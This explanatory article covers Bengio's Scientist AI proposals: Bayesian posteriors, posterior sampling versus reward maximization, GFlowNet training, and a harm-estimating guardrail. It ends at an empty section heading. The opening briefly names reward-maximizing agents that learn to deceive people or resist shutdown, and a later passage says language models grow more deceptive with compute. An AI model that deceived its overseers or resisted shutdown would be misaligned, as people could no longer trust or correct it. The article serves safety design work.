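# Posterior sampling in place of reward maximization in Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI designs

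## Theories, posteriors and three ways of using them

Scientist AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that would estimate how probable theories and statements are without having goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio developed the idea with colleagues at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. They worry that an AI agent that learns to maximize a reward may also learn to deceive people or resist shutdown, since deception and survival are useful for almost any goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general design, in which one component generates theories to explain data and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest version,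 with a formal argument for its safety.

Both versions are based on Bayesian inference. A Scientist AI would weigh competing theories by how simple they are and how well they explain the data, and every theory would count in proportion to its weight, whereas much of machine learning looks for a single model that scores well and relies on it. The 2025 paper names generative flow networks (GFlowNets) as one way to weigh theories like this. A GFlowNet is a neural network that learns to sample objects with probability proportional to a score, so once trained, it produces a theory with twice the score twice as often instead of searching for the one with the highest score.

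AI safety researchers call restraint of roughly this sort mild optimization, which means pursuing an objective in a deliberately limited way instead of searching for the extreme option. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes it as pursuing an objective "without trying too hard". Its example of the opposite is a system told to make 1,000 paperclips that uses every resource it can reach to make sure of the count. The *Mild Optimization* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, presents mildness as a remedy for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes hard for it. A longer article on the site gives "soft optimization" as a synonym and describes an AI that paints one car pink, as asked, and then stops. Mildness is harder to specify than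 this example suggests. If a system may accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of producing enough paperclips, it could accept the first plan it considers, which might be to make as many as is physically possible. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted range of options, are one attempt to do better.

Is drawing theories from a posterior a case of mild optimization? And does the safety case for Scientist AI rest on the sampling, the target that the system tries to approximate, or the absence of goals? Answering the first question doesn't settle the second, because sampling could be mild and still contribute little to safety if most of it comes from the target and the absence of goals.

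### Prior, likelihood and posterior

A theory (or hypothesis) is a candidate explanation of some data. In Bengio's proposals it is usually a causal model, a description in language or code of what causes what. Bayesian reasoning attaches three quantities to each theory H, given data D. The prior, P(H), is the theory's weight before the data come in. The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability that the theory gives to the data. The posterior, P(H | D), is the theory's weight afterward, and Bayes' theorem ties the three together:

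P(H | D) = P(H) × P(D | H) / P(D)

The divisor P(D) is the sum of P(H) × P(D | H) over all the theories under consideration. It is the same for every theory, so dividing by it makes the posterior weights add up to one without changing their ratios.

Mitchell's textbook chapter *Bayesian Learning* works through a medical example. A certain cancer affects 0.8% of the population. A laboratory test comes back positive for 98% of people who have it and 3% of people who do not. A patient tests positive. For the hypothesis "cancer", the product of prior and likelihood is 0.008 × 0.98, or about 0.0078; for "no cancer", it is 0.992 × 0.03, or about 0.0298. Dividing each product by their sum gives cancer a posterior probability of 0.21. The positive result has raised the probability of cancer about twenty-six-fold, but "no cancer" is still more probable. Statisticians call the hypothesis with the highest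 posterior probability the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, hypothesis. A doctor who acted only on the MAP hypothesis would send this patient home despite a 21% chance of cancer.

In the medical case, the prior comes from population statistics. No such statistics exist for theories about the world at large, so Bengio bases the prior on simplicity. In an earlier essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he suggests a prior proportional to 2 to the power −L, where L is the theory's length in bits when written in a chosen language. Each extra bit halves the prior, which makes this a numerical form of Occam's razor. According to the 2025 paper, the choice of language matters and remains unsettled.

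Data often rules out many theories, but keeping track of several can still be necessary even with unlimited data. Bengio's essay cites a result from the theory of causality that several causal models can fit the same observations equally well, however many there are. If two quantities always rise and fall together, we may not be able to tell from observation alone which one drives the other, or whether something else drives both. The remaining models agree about everything observed so far but disagree about what would happen if someone intervened to change one of the quantities. Whether an action is safe also depends on the effects of intervening.

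### What "reward" means for a theory

The GFlowNet literature calls the score that governs sampling a reward, which is an unlucky word in this setting. In reinforcement learning a reward is a payoff that an agent collects for what it does, and the agent learns to collect more. For theories, the term means something much drier. Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, had a GFlowNet generate diagrams whose arrows show which variables in a dataset depend on which. They defined the reward of a diagram G as

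R(G) = P(G) × P(D | G)

This reward is the prior times the likelihood, which is the numerator of Bayes' theorem. A sampler that produces diagrams in proportion to the reward therefore produces them in proportion to their posterior probability. It never has to calculate P(D), a sum over every possible diagram that quickly becomes too large to compute.

*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) describes the reward as an "unnormalized probability", a non-negative number that becomes a probability when divided by the total across all theories. *Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, 2025) notes that the reward depends on a fixed dataset. Once the data and the prior are settled, so is every theory's reward, and no later event can change it. However, a fixed reward doesn't settle what a network might turn into while it learns to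 sample theories in proportion to it.

### Three theories and one action

Suppose three theories remain plausible after the data are in. Theory A is the shortest, B is one bit longer than A, and C is one bit longer than B, so their priors are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The likelihoods are in the opposite order, with C fitting the data best. An AI agent proposes an action, and each theory gives a probability that the action will do serious harm.

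| Theory | Relative prior | Likelihood | Reward (prior × likelihood) | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| B | 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| C | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The rewards add up to 0.40, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior weights. Before the agent acts, a guardrail blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold, here 5%. Whether it blocks an action depends on how it combines the three theories into one probability of harm.

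**The MAP choice.** The guardrail can use only the theory with the highest posterior weight. That is A, so the guardrail reports a 1% probability of harm and allows the action. The drawback is that even a large shift in the other theories' weights may not change the report. If C's weight rose from 0.2 to 0.49 at the expense of B, A would still lead slightly and the report would still be 1%. Relying on one theory can also err toward caution. Maximum likelihood, a standard training method that leaves out the prior, would select C and report 90%.

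**One posterior sample.** The guardrail can instead draw a single theory at random, with the posterior weights as the probabilities. In 80% of draws it gets A or B, reports 1% and allows the action. In the other 20% it gets C, reports 90% and blocks the action. Theory C now determines some decisions, but the guardrail still relies on only one theory each time.

**The posterior average.** Or the guardrail can let all three theories contribute in proportion to their weights:

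0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.005 + 0.003 + 0.18 = 0.188

Statisticians call this kind of probability the posterior predictive. Here it is 18.8%, nearly four times the threshold, so the guardrail blocks the action. Nearly all of the total comes from C. Given the harm figures in the table, a weight of only about 4.5% on C would be enough to push the average past the threshold. However, if A or B is true, the guardrail has blocked an action that was almost certainly harmless.

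Bengio and colleagues use a similar case in the 2025 paper to argue for the Bayesian approach. If two explanations fit the data equally well and one of them predicts harm, they want the system to estimate the overall probability of harm instead of picking an explanation arbitrarily. They object that the ordinary training objective does nothing to discourage an arbitrary choice. A network that puts all its belief in one good explanation scores as well as one that spreads its belief over several, but it will be confidently wrong whenever an explanation it neglected is the right one.

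### One draw or many

Using a single draw is an established method that textbooks call the Gibbs algorithm, and it has respectable guarantees. Vidal's *Bayes Optimal Classifier* and the University of Minnesota Duluth's lecture slides *Bayesian Learning* both use a standard example with three hypotheses, whose posterior weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The leading hypothesis classifies a new case as positive, and the other two classify it as negative. The MAP choice is therefore positive, while the weighted vote is 60 to 40 for negative. If the weights are right, the MAP choice is wrong 60% of the time and the vote 40% of the time. A single draw is wrong 48% of the time, which is the chance that the drawn hypothesis and the true one classify the case differently (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6).

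Riddle (1998) records in her course notes that the expected error of the Gibbs algorithm is at most twice that of the full weighted vote, provided, roughly, that the truth is a random draw from the learner's prior. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives the reverse bound: the vote's error is never more than twice that of a single draw, because the vote is wrong only where hypotheses with at least half of the posterior weight are wrong. The same work calls this bound pessimistic, since one usually expects the vote to do much better. People may well manage with something like the Gibbs algorithm. In *One and Done?*, Vul and colleagues (2014) discuss evidence that human decisions often look as if they rest on one or a few samples from a posterior.

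These bounds, however, count every mistake equally. That works for classifying ordinary cases, where a doubled error rate is a nuisance, but it is the wrong standard for a guardrail against catastrophe, where wrongly allowing one action may do far more harm than wrongly blocking many.

A guardrail could also use sampling to estimate the overall probability of harm, by drawing many theories from the posterior and averaging the probability of harm under each. This is known as Monte Carlo estimation. With ten independent draws from the three theories above, a single appearance of C lifts the average over 5%, so the guardrail allows the action only if C never comes up. The chance of that is 0.8 to the tenth power, about 11%. With twenty draws it falls to about 1%. As the number of draws grows, the estimate approaches 0.188 and the decision depends less on chance. But more draws don't help if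 the sampler never produces C, because the estimate will stay at 1% even after a million draws. Bengio's essay calls such omissions missing modes and treats them as the most serious danger for an approximate system.

"Posterior sampling" can refer to two different things. A system can draw one theory and act on it, which makes its behavior random, like that of a quantilizer, which carries out the action it randomly picks. Or it can draw many theories to estimate an average, in which case the randomness is only part of the calculation. Adding up the contributions of all the theories exactly would give the same answer without sampling, and the guardrail would be just as safe. The Scientist AI papers mostly describe the averaging kind. In the 2025 design, a neural network learns to approximate the posterior predictive. In the 2026 design, according to Bengio and colleagues, the system either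 estimates the probability directly or averages over a small set of sampled statements. In the three-theory example, the guardrail stops the harmful action because C keeps its weight of 0.2 in the final number.

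## What the Scientist AI proposals use posterior sampling for

Theory C can only stop a harmful action if some part of the system preserves its weight. In the 2025 design, a sampler does this, and C has a weight of 0.2 because it makes up a fifth of the theories drawn. In the 2026 design, one network estimates probabilities directly, and sampling mostly helps choose which statements that network should evaluate. GFlowNets, which are prominent in the 2025 design, have almost no place in the 2026 design.

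### Sampled theories as training data

In the 2025 paper's design, a world model generates theories and an inference machine answers questions. Each question is a pair (X, Y), where X describes a situation and Y is a possible answer, and the inference machine returns the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory between questions. Bengio and colleagues express both theories and questions as logical statements because they want the probability that something is true rather than the probability that someone would put it in those words.

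The world model does the posterior sampling. Each sample is a piece of a causal model, consisting of a few statements about the world, their values, and a record of which ones directly cause which. The samples become synthetic training data for the inference machine, a separate neural network. In the earlier example with three theories, 50% of the simulated cases would come from a world in which A holds, 30% from one in which B holds, and 20% from one in which C holds. Harm would follow the proposed action in 18.8% of all cases. A network that learned to predict well across the mixture would therefore output 18.8%, the posterior average, and the guardrail would not have to sample theories when a question came in.

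The second network is needed because exact calculation is infeasible for most questions. In the paper's example, it is fairly easy to estimate how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining. Working backward from wet grass to rain is harder because we have to consider every combination of rain, snow, sleet and sprinklers, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of possible causes. An amortized network does most of this computation once, during training, and can then answer each question quickly but approximately.

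Bengio and colleagues also expect this arrangement to need less real data. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became better than any human by training on games it generated from the rules. A learned world model could similarly supply training examples, including dangerous situations that are rare in real data. However, the rules of Go are known exactly, while a Scientist AI would have to infer how the world works. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind have generally done worse when they had to learn the world model.

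Errors in a learned model carry over into every example it simulates. If the model is a single best-fitting theory, a system that uses it to search for good plans may find what Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures", plans that look excellent only because the theory is wrong. This risk is one of their reasons for keeping several theories.

The proposals also use sampling for hard questions. The inference machine could spend extra time generating short explanations before it answers, and a GFlowNet objective could train it to favor explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the answer. This is a refinement to the inference machine in the 2025 paper, but it is close to sampling's main role in the 2026 design.

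### Maximizing reward and matching it

Bengio and colleagues compare maximum likelihood to reward maximization in reinforcement learning, where training can settle on any one strategy that does better than similar ones. They compare Bayesian inference to reward matching, which is meant to find all the ways to get a high reward.

Suppose two strategies each earn a reward of 10 and a third earns 1. A system can get the maximum average reward of 10 by always using the first strategy, always using the second, or mixing the two in any proportion. Reward maximization doesn't distinguish among these options, so accidents of training determine which one we get. Reward matching has only one solution, which is to use the three strategies with probabilities in the ratio 10 : 10 : 1, or about 48%, 48% and 5%.

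If the first reward rises slightly, to 10.1, a perfect maximizer has to abandon the second strategy altogether, while under matching every probability changes by less than half a percentage point. Matching therefore continues to cover the good options when their rewards differ slightly.

To apply this to theories, we replace the strategies with theories and the reward with prior times likelihood. Maximizing that product gives the maximum a posteriori (MAP) theory rather than the maximum likelihood theory, but both methods rely on a single theory.

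A bigger limitation of the analogy is that matching only determines how a system spreads its choices, and the reward can still be anything. If the reward were the money a plan earns, a matching system would pick a plan that earns ten times as much ten times as often, and it would pick harmful plans in proportion to their profits. That may be milder than always choosing the most profitable plan, but the system would still favor plans for their results. Bengio and colleagues use the comparison to argue against overconfidence. I think it works well for that purpose, but it gives no reason to expect a matching system to lack goals.

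The paper notes that some "entropy-regularized" versions of ordinary training objectives, which add a bonus for randomness, also push a system to cover all the plausible hypotheses, as GFlowNets do.

### A single target, and the compute to reach it

Bengio and colleagues also argue for safety from the fact that the matching distribution is unique. Only one distribution over theories is proportional to prior times likelihood, and averaging over it gives one correct probability for each question. A system that reports this probability has no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on the world. Some questions have no defined probability, such as those whose conditions contradict each other, and Bengio and colleagues want guardrails to catch these.

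Bengio and colleagues also argue that more computing power would bring the system closer to its target. The training loss of a GFlowNet is zero only when the network samples in the right proportions. The world model can generate as many examples as developers have the compute to train on, so the supply of data doesn't limit how closely the inference machine can approach the posterior average. They contrast this with today's language models, which they describe as becoming more prone to deception as developers train them with more compute.

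The argument is about the limit of unlimited compute, and a real system could fall well short of it. One reason is that the sampler learns a theory's score only by trying it. The paper compares this to a visually impaired person with an altimeter trying to find every mountain in the world. They may guess well from the terrain they have covered, but they can't be sure they have found every peak without visiting every spot on the map. Undiscovered peaks correspond to modes the sampler has missed. The 2025 paper suggests starting the system with all existing scientific theories. This would keep it from overlooking anything scientists have already proposed, but it wouldn't guarantee finding a better theory that nobody has thought of.

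For a large theory, calculating the likelihood (the probability of the data given the theory) is intractable, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could estimate it. Theories that are hard to calculate with will then seem to fit the data worse than they do. Bengio and colleagues see this partly as an advantage, since it would explain why we need chemistry as well as quantum physics. The equations of quantum physics are more general, but nobody can work out what they predict for large molecules.

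But because the likelihood is estimated, the data and the prior no longer determine the sampler's reward by themselves. The estimate can change as the inference machine improves, even without new data. And a theory that predicts harm through a complicated mechanism could lose weight simply because the mechanism takes a lot of compute to simulate.

### Proposing and judging

*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical white paper by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, instead divides the work between a "generator" that proposes hypotheses and arguments and an "estimator" that judges how probable they are. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided that the estimator can evaluate them impartially. The paper compares this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good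 use of a powerful prover without trusting it.

Under this division, sampling can be less exact. In the 2025 design, a theory that the sampler draws too rarely gets too little weight in the training data, so any distortion in the sampling carries over to the answers. A generator that only makes suggestions can make them in the wrong proportions, because the estimator supplies the weights.

The white paper doesn't mention GFlowNets, but its design still averages over theories that fit the data equally well. Fornasiere and colleagues add that the system should have no drive to run an experiment that would decide between those theories.

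### The 2026 pipeline

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call the two parts the Predictor and the Explainer and place them in a pipeline that runs from raw text to a released answer.

The first stage, contextualization, rewrites the training data to separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven statements enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that an ordinary language model trained on an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat would learn to repeat them. A model trained on contextualized data would mostly learn about the people who make such claims, and would still have to infer from the evidence whether the Earth is flat.

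The Predictor takes a statement and a context and estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. The Predictor can answer directly, in a single pass through the network, or with help from the Explainer. The Explainer suggests latent statements (ones whose truth nobody has observed) that seem relevant to the question. The system then samples their truth values from the Predictor and averages over the samples to get the final answer.

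Suppose the question is whether a bridge will fail within ten years, and the Explainer suggests the statement "the steel has a hidden crack". The Predictor gives the crack a probability of 10%. It puts the chance of failure at 60% with a crack and 1% without one. Averaging over the two cases gives

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.069

or 6.9%. If the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, it would also have given 6.9% when asked directly, and it would reach the same figure by way of any other latent statement. The Explainer's choice of statements would then make no difference to the answer, apart from random error when the system draws only a few samples.

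The Explainer is useful because a real network won't be perfectly consistent. The Predictor might give 2% when queried directly, in which case at least one of its estimates must be wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, the training objective penalizes inconsistencies like this. They describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation and "not an independent source of truth". It can still leave the error in place by omission, since the 2% stands if the Explainer never generates the possibility of a crack. Such an omission is probably less serious than in the 2025 design, where a theory that the sampler never draws is missing from the synthetic data altogether, because the Predictor may have learned something about hidden cracks from its other training.

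During training, whenever a record says that someone claimed X, the Explainer must include X itself among the latent statements. The Predictor then has to estimate whether X is true as well as how likely people are to claim it. Otherwise, a system trained mostly on records of what people said might learn only to predict what they would say.

The last stage is the scaffold, a layer of ordinary code that calls the Predictor and other tools and decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it uses the Predictor as a guardrail to estimate the probability of harm with and without releasing it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The scaffold therefore withholds the number and returns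 "noprediction". The scaffold can pursue aims, such as avoiding harm, but its designers must write them as criteria that people can audit. The Predictor's training must never reward it for the effects of its answers.

### An objective with one minimum

The 2026 paper states what the Predictor's training should achieve without fixing a method. Write Pₙ for the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset of n observations, Q for a Predictor, and J(Q) for the training objective, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Requirement 3.34 of the paper is that

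J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every Q other than Pₙ

A Predictor reaches zero penalty only if it gives the posterior probability for every question in the chosen family. If it reports 1% where the posterior probability is 18.8%, its penalty is above zero, however good its other answers are. The requirement applies only to the answers, so two networks with quite different weights could both reach zero.

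The main text of this version doesn't name GFlowNets, though a footnote to the requirement cites the work by Deleu and colleagues on sampling causal diagrams as "an early implementation". In describing the Explainer, Bengio and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Hu and colleagues, who used a GFlowNet objective to train a language model to sample chains of reasoning. GFlowNets are therefore a precedent for the 2026 design, but the argument would work equally well with any other training method that met the requirement.

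It is less clear what that method would be. Nobody can directly measure a Predictor's distance from the posterior, because the posterior for theories of the world at large can't be calculated. GFlowNets could avoid this problem because they need only the prior times the likelihood for the theories they try. The 2026 paper lists efficient approximation of the posterior, which was the task of GFlowNets in the earlier design, as an open problem.

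Even with a suitable objective, training might never get close to the minimum. The paper assumes that it does, meaning that large errors become vanishingly rare among the questions people actually ask. It uses this assumption to prove a property called epistemic caution. For example, as training continues, it becomes vanishingly rare for the Predictor to give a probability below 5% when the posterior probability is above 10%. Such underestimates are the most important mistakes for a guardrail to avoid, because it has to detect harm that the evidence makes plausible. But the Predictor can still give overconfident answers to rare questions, and an unusual plan for causing harm might well raise such questions.

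The authors also concede that the error rate need not fall steadily as data and compute increase. The 2025 paper makes a stronger claim, that accuracy improves reliably with computing power.

### How much has been built

The 2025 paper proposes fine-tuning an existing frontier model in the short term to generate explanatory hypotheses and using the result as a guardrail. The long-term aim is to train the full system from scratch on the Bayesian objective. According to the paper, researchers had tried these sampling methods only on specialized theories short enough for networks much smaller than frontier models, and had yet to show how to scale them up. A sampler that works on diagrams of a few variables is encouraging, but it doesn't tell us much about whether one could find the important theories in a space that includes all of science.

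The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It gives requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. It also rules out starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model, although it says experiments on such a hybrid could provide evidence about the approach. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as "currently underway", with tests of each component at increasing scales, but give no results.

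Some of the tests that Bengio and colleagues propose do not require a complete system. Researchers could check whether a Predictor gives the same probability to a statement and its paraphrase, or whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" in fields where its training data contained mostly claims. They could also read samples from the Explainer to see whether its latent statements describe the world or only what people say.

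## How a generative flow network learns to sample in proportion to reward

Sampling from a posterior would be easy if we could list every theory and add up the rewards, but the list soon becomes too long. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu et al.) counts 29,281 possible causal diagrams for five variables and describes listing them all as infeasible for more than five.

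The traditional solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts from one diagram and keeps making small random changes, preferring those that raise the reward. If it runs long enough, it visits diagrams in proportion to their reward. However, it can spend a very long time in one group of high-reward diagrams, because reaching another group requires passing through low-reward ones.

A GFlowNet learns to build each sample from scratch. Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced the method in 2021, and *GFlowNet Foundations* (Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues, 2021) developed much of the theory. Most generative models learn from a dataset of good examples, but a GFlowNet needs only a function that scores whatever it builds. Like other amortized networks, it does its compute-heavy searching during training.

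### Building a theory in steps

A GFlowNet starts from an empty object and adds one piece at a time until it selects a stop action. For a causal diagram, the pieces are arrows. Deleu's thesis, *Generative Flow Networks*, calls the method an ideal fit for these diagrams because they break up naturally into separate arrows.

Suppose the three theories from the guardrail example are built from two possible clauses, x and y. Clause x takes one bit to write down and clause y takes two. Theory A contains only x, theory B contains only y, and theory C contains both. Their lengths are one, two and three bits, so their priors have the same 4 : 2 : 1 ratio as before. Their rewards are still 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08. The empty theory doesn't count as an answer, so the sampler has to add at least one clause.

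There is one way to build A and one way to build B, but there are two ways to build C, since either clause can come first. If the sampler gave each route a weight equal to the reward at its end, C would count twice, and its probability would be 0.16 / 0.48, or 33%, instead of 20%. The error would be far worse for larger objects. Deleu and colleagues note that a diagram with k arrows has k! possible routes, so a diagram with ten arrows has more than 3.6 million. A sampler that ignored this would heavily favor complicated theories, which the prior is meant to penalize.

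### Flow as probability

GFlowNets handle multiple routes to the same object by tracking "flow", which Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, compare to water running through pipes. The water enters at the empty object, divides wherever the sampler has a choice, and rejoins where different routes lead to the same partial object. None of it leaks, and the amount reaching each finished object must equal that object's reward.

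In the example, 0.40 units enter, the sum of the three rewards. C must receive 0.08 units, and we can send half by each route. The partial theory x must then receive 0.24 units, with 0.20 going to A and 0.04 toward C. The partial theory y must receive 0.16 units, with 0.12 going to B and 0.04 toward C.

| Partial theory | Flow in | Next step | Flow out | Probability of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
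| Empty | 0.40 | add x | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Empty | 0.40 | add y | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| x | 0.24 | stop, giving A | 0.20 | 5/6 |
| x | 0.24 | add y | 0.04 | 1/6 |
| y | 0.16 | stop, giving B | 0.12 | 3/4 |
| y | 0.16 | add x | 0.04 | 1/4 |
| x and y | 0.08 | stop, giving C | 0.08 | 1 |

The last column shows each outgoing flow divided by the flow that came in. These ratios are the probabilities that make up the forward policy, the rule the sampler follows when it builds something. Multiplying the probabilities along each route gives 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 for A and 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3 for B. C gets 0.6 × 1/6 by one route and 0.4 × 1/4 by the other, for a total of 0.2. These are the posterior weights of the three theories.

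A generative flow network also has a backward policy, which takes finished objects apart. For each object, it gives the probability that a particular piece was the last one added. The even split of C's flow corresponds to a backward policy that removes x or y with equal probability. A different split would also have worked, but with different forward probabilities. Gritsaev, Morozov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimizing Backward Policies in GFlowNets via Trajectory Likelihood Maximization* that for any fixed backward policy, exactly one forward policy samples correctly. They also explain that training with a fixed backward policy is equivalent to a kind of reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness. Developers can fix the backward policy in advance or train it together with the forward policy, which is often faster but can be less stable.

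### The trajectory balance loss

In the example we could work out the flows because we knew all the rewards. A real GFlowNet has to learn them by trial and error. It builds an object, looks up the reward, and adjusts its probabilities to reduce a loss. The loss that Whitammer and colleagues propose compares the two policies along one complete route:

L(τ) = ( log [ Z × P_F(τ) / ( R(x) × P_B(τ) ) ] )²

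- τ (tau) is the route, a series of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from the empty object s₀ to the finished object sₙ = x.
- P_F(τ) is the probability of building x by this route. It is the product of the forward probabilities P_F(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) of all the steps.
- P_B(τ) is the probability of taking x apart by the same route in reverse. It is the product of the backward probabilities P_B(sₜ₋₁ | sₜ).
- R(x) is the reward of the finished object.
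- Z is a single number that the network learns, its current estimate of the total reward of all objects.

The loss is zero when Z × P_F(τ) equals R(x) × P_B(τ), and it grows as the two sides move apart. For the route that adds x, then y, and stops at C, the probabilities in the table give 0.40 × 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.04 on the left side and 0.08 × 1/2 = 0.04 on the right, so the loss is zero.

An untrained network might start with Z = 1 and choose between its options at random. On the same route, the left side would be 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side 0.04, giving a loss of about 3.4. On the route to A, the two sides would be 0.25 and 0.20, giving a loss of about 0.05. Training therefore mainly lowers Z and makes the network less likely to add y after x.

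Now suppose the loss is zero on every possible route. Then for each route that ends in x,

Z × P_F(τ) = R(x) × P_B(τ)

We can add up both sides over all the routes to x. On the left, the forward probabilities add up to P(x), the overall probability that the sampler produces x. On the right, the backward probabilities add up to one, because taking x apart always leads back to the empty object by one route or another. This leaves Z × P(x) = R(x), or

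P(x) = R(x) / Z

The probabilities of all the finished objects must add up to one, so Z must equal the sum of their rewards. When the objects are theories, this sum is P(D), the denominator in Bayes' theorem, and the network has learned it without adding up the rewards of every theory.

Two earlier losses have the same minimum as trajectory balance but compare flows locally. Flow matching compares the flow into each partial object with the flow out of it, and detailed balance compares the flow across a single step in both directions. When a sampler trained with either loss discovers a new object with a high reward, training first corrects the last steps of the route, and the correction may reach the early steps only after many more updates. Trajectory balance adjusts the whole route at once, but according to Whitammer and colleagues, its updates can be noisier.

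### Molecules and peptides

The 2021 paper that introduced GFlowNets used them to design small molecules that might bind to a particular protein. Whitammer and colleagues repeated the task with their new loss. The sampler assembles a molecule from at most eight building blocks, with between about 100 and 2,000 options at each step, which allows roughly 10¹⁶ molecules. The reward is an estimate of how strongly the molecule binds, made by a neural network trained to predict the results of computer simulations.

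An estimate like this can be wrong, which is one reason to want many different candidates instead of only the highest-scoring one. If the scoring network overrates one family of molecules, a varied set will still contain others worth testing in the laboratory.

Nobody can check all 10¹⁶ molecules, so Whitammer and colleagues took a set that the sampler had not seen in training and compared each molecule's reward with the probability that the sampler would produce it. For a perfect sampler, the logarithms of the two would have a correlation of 1. Trajectory balance gave a significantly higher correlation than the earlier losses, and its 1,000 best molecules were more varied than those from flow matching.

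In another experiment, several methods generated peptides, short protein sequences, that might kill microbes. The reward was a classifier's probability that a sequence works. Each method generated 2,048 sequences, and the 100 with the highest rewards were compared. The GFlowNet's best 100 had an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.80 and 0.79 for two reinforcement learning methods that maximize reward with a bonus for randomness. Its sequences were also more varied, with two of them differing by about 18 edits on average, compared with 8 and 7 for the other methods. But comparing only the best 100 gives little evidence about whether the GFlowNet generated all the others in the right proportions, which a Scientist AI would depend on.

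### Causal diagrams

The experiments by Deleu and colleagues come closer to what a Scientist AI would need, because their rewards are prior times likelihood and their samples are theories, though very small ones. As their sampler adds arrows, a filter rules out any that would create a loop. They trained it with a version of detailed balance that doesn't require rescoring the whole diagram after each new arrow, because an arrow changes only the part of the score that concerns the variable it points to. The follow-up, *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, extends the approach so that one network samples the model's numerical parameters along with the diagram.

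Deleu and colleagues tested the method with five variables, few enough to calculate the exact posterior. They generated 100 data points from a random diagram, trained the sampler, and measured how often particular arrows and paths appeared in its samples. They repeated this with 20 different diagrams, and the frequencies correlated strongly with the exact probabilities. This is probably the most direct evidence that the method works in practice as it should in theory, though only for a problem small enough to solve without it.

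For larger problems, the paper compares the sampler with six other methods: two forms of MCMC (MC³ and Gadget), two that fit diagrams to resampled data (Bootstrap GES and Bootstrap PC), and two that fit an approximate distribution directly (DiBS and BCD Nets). On simulated data with 20 variables, the GFlowNet was competitive with all of them. It was still competitive with 50 variables, but its results varied more between datasets, which the paper attributes partly to a network that hadn't fully learned to balance its flows.

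The results on real data are harder to interpret. The researchers used 853 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells and compared the sampled diagrams with a 17-arrow diagram that biologists had proposed. One measure is the chance that a method ranks an arrow in the biologists' diagram above one outside it. Guessing scores 0.5, the GFlowNet scored 0.541, and the other methods scored between 0.479 and 0.548. Another measure counts the changes needed to turn a sampled diagram into the biologists' diagram. The GFlowNet needed 22.9 on average, and the best method, BCD Nets, needed 18.1. But a diagram with no arrows would need only 17, so this measure mostly favors methods that draw few arrows. Deleu and colleagues also warn that the biologists' diagram may not be complete or realistic.

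The GFlowNet's samples did at least cover many different groups of diagrams that fit the data equally well, whereas 1,000 samples from BCD Nets contained only two distinct diagrams.

A further test, with 11 variables, added data from experiments in which researchers had disturbed some of the proteins. Earlier work had calculated the exact posterior probability of each arrow for this dataset, and those probabilities scored 0.816 on the ranking measure. The GFlowNet scored 0.700, better than the MCMC method MC³ at 0.665 but well short of the exact posterior it was supposed to approximate.

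More data can also make training harder. Suppose one theory gives each observation a probability 1% higher than a rival does. Its likelihood is 2.7 times the rival's after 100 observations, and more than 10⁴³ times the rival's after 10,000. Deleu and colleagues found that their sampler became harder to train as the dataset grew, because adding a single arrow could raise or lower the reward enormously. Rescaling the rewards would make training easier, but the sampler would then learn a distribution other than the posterior. This difficulty matters for Scientist AI because it is meant to learn from most of what people have written and measured.

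### Language models

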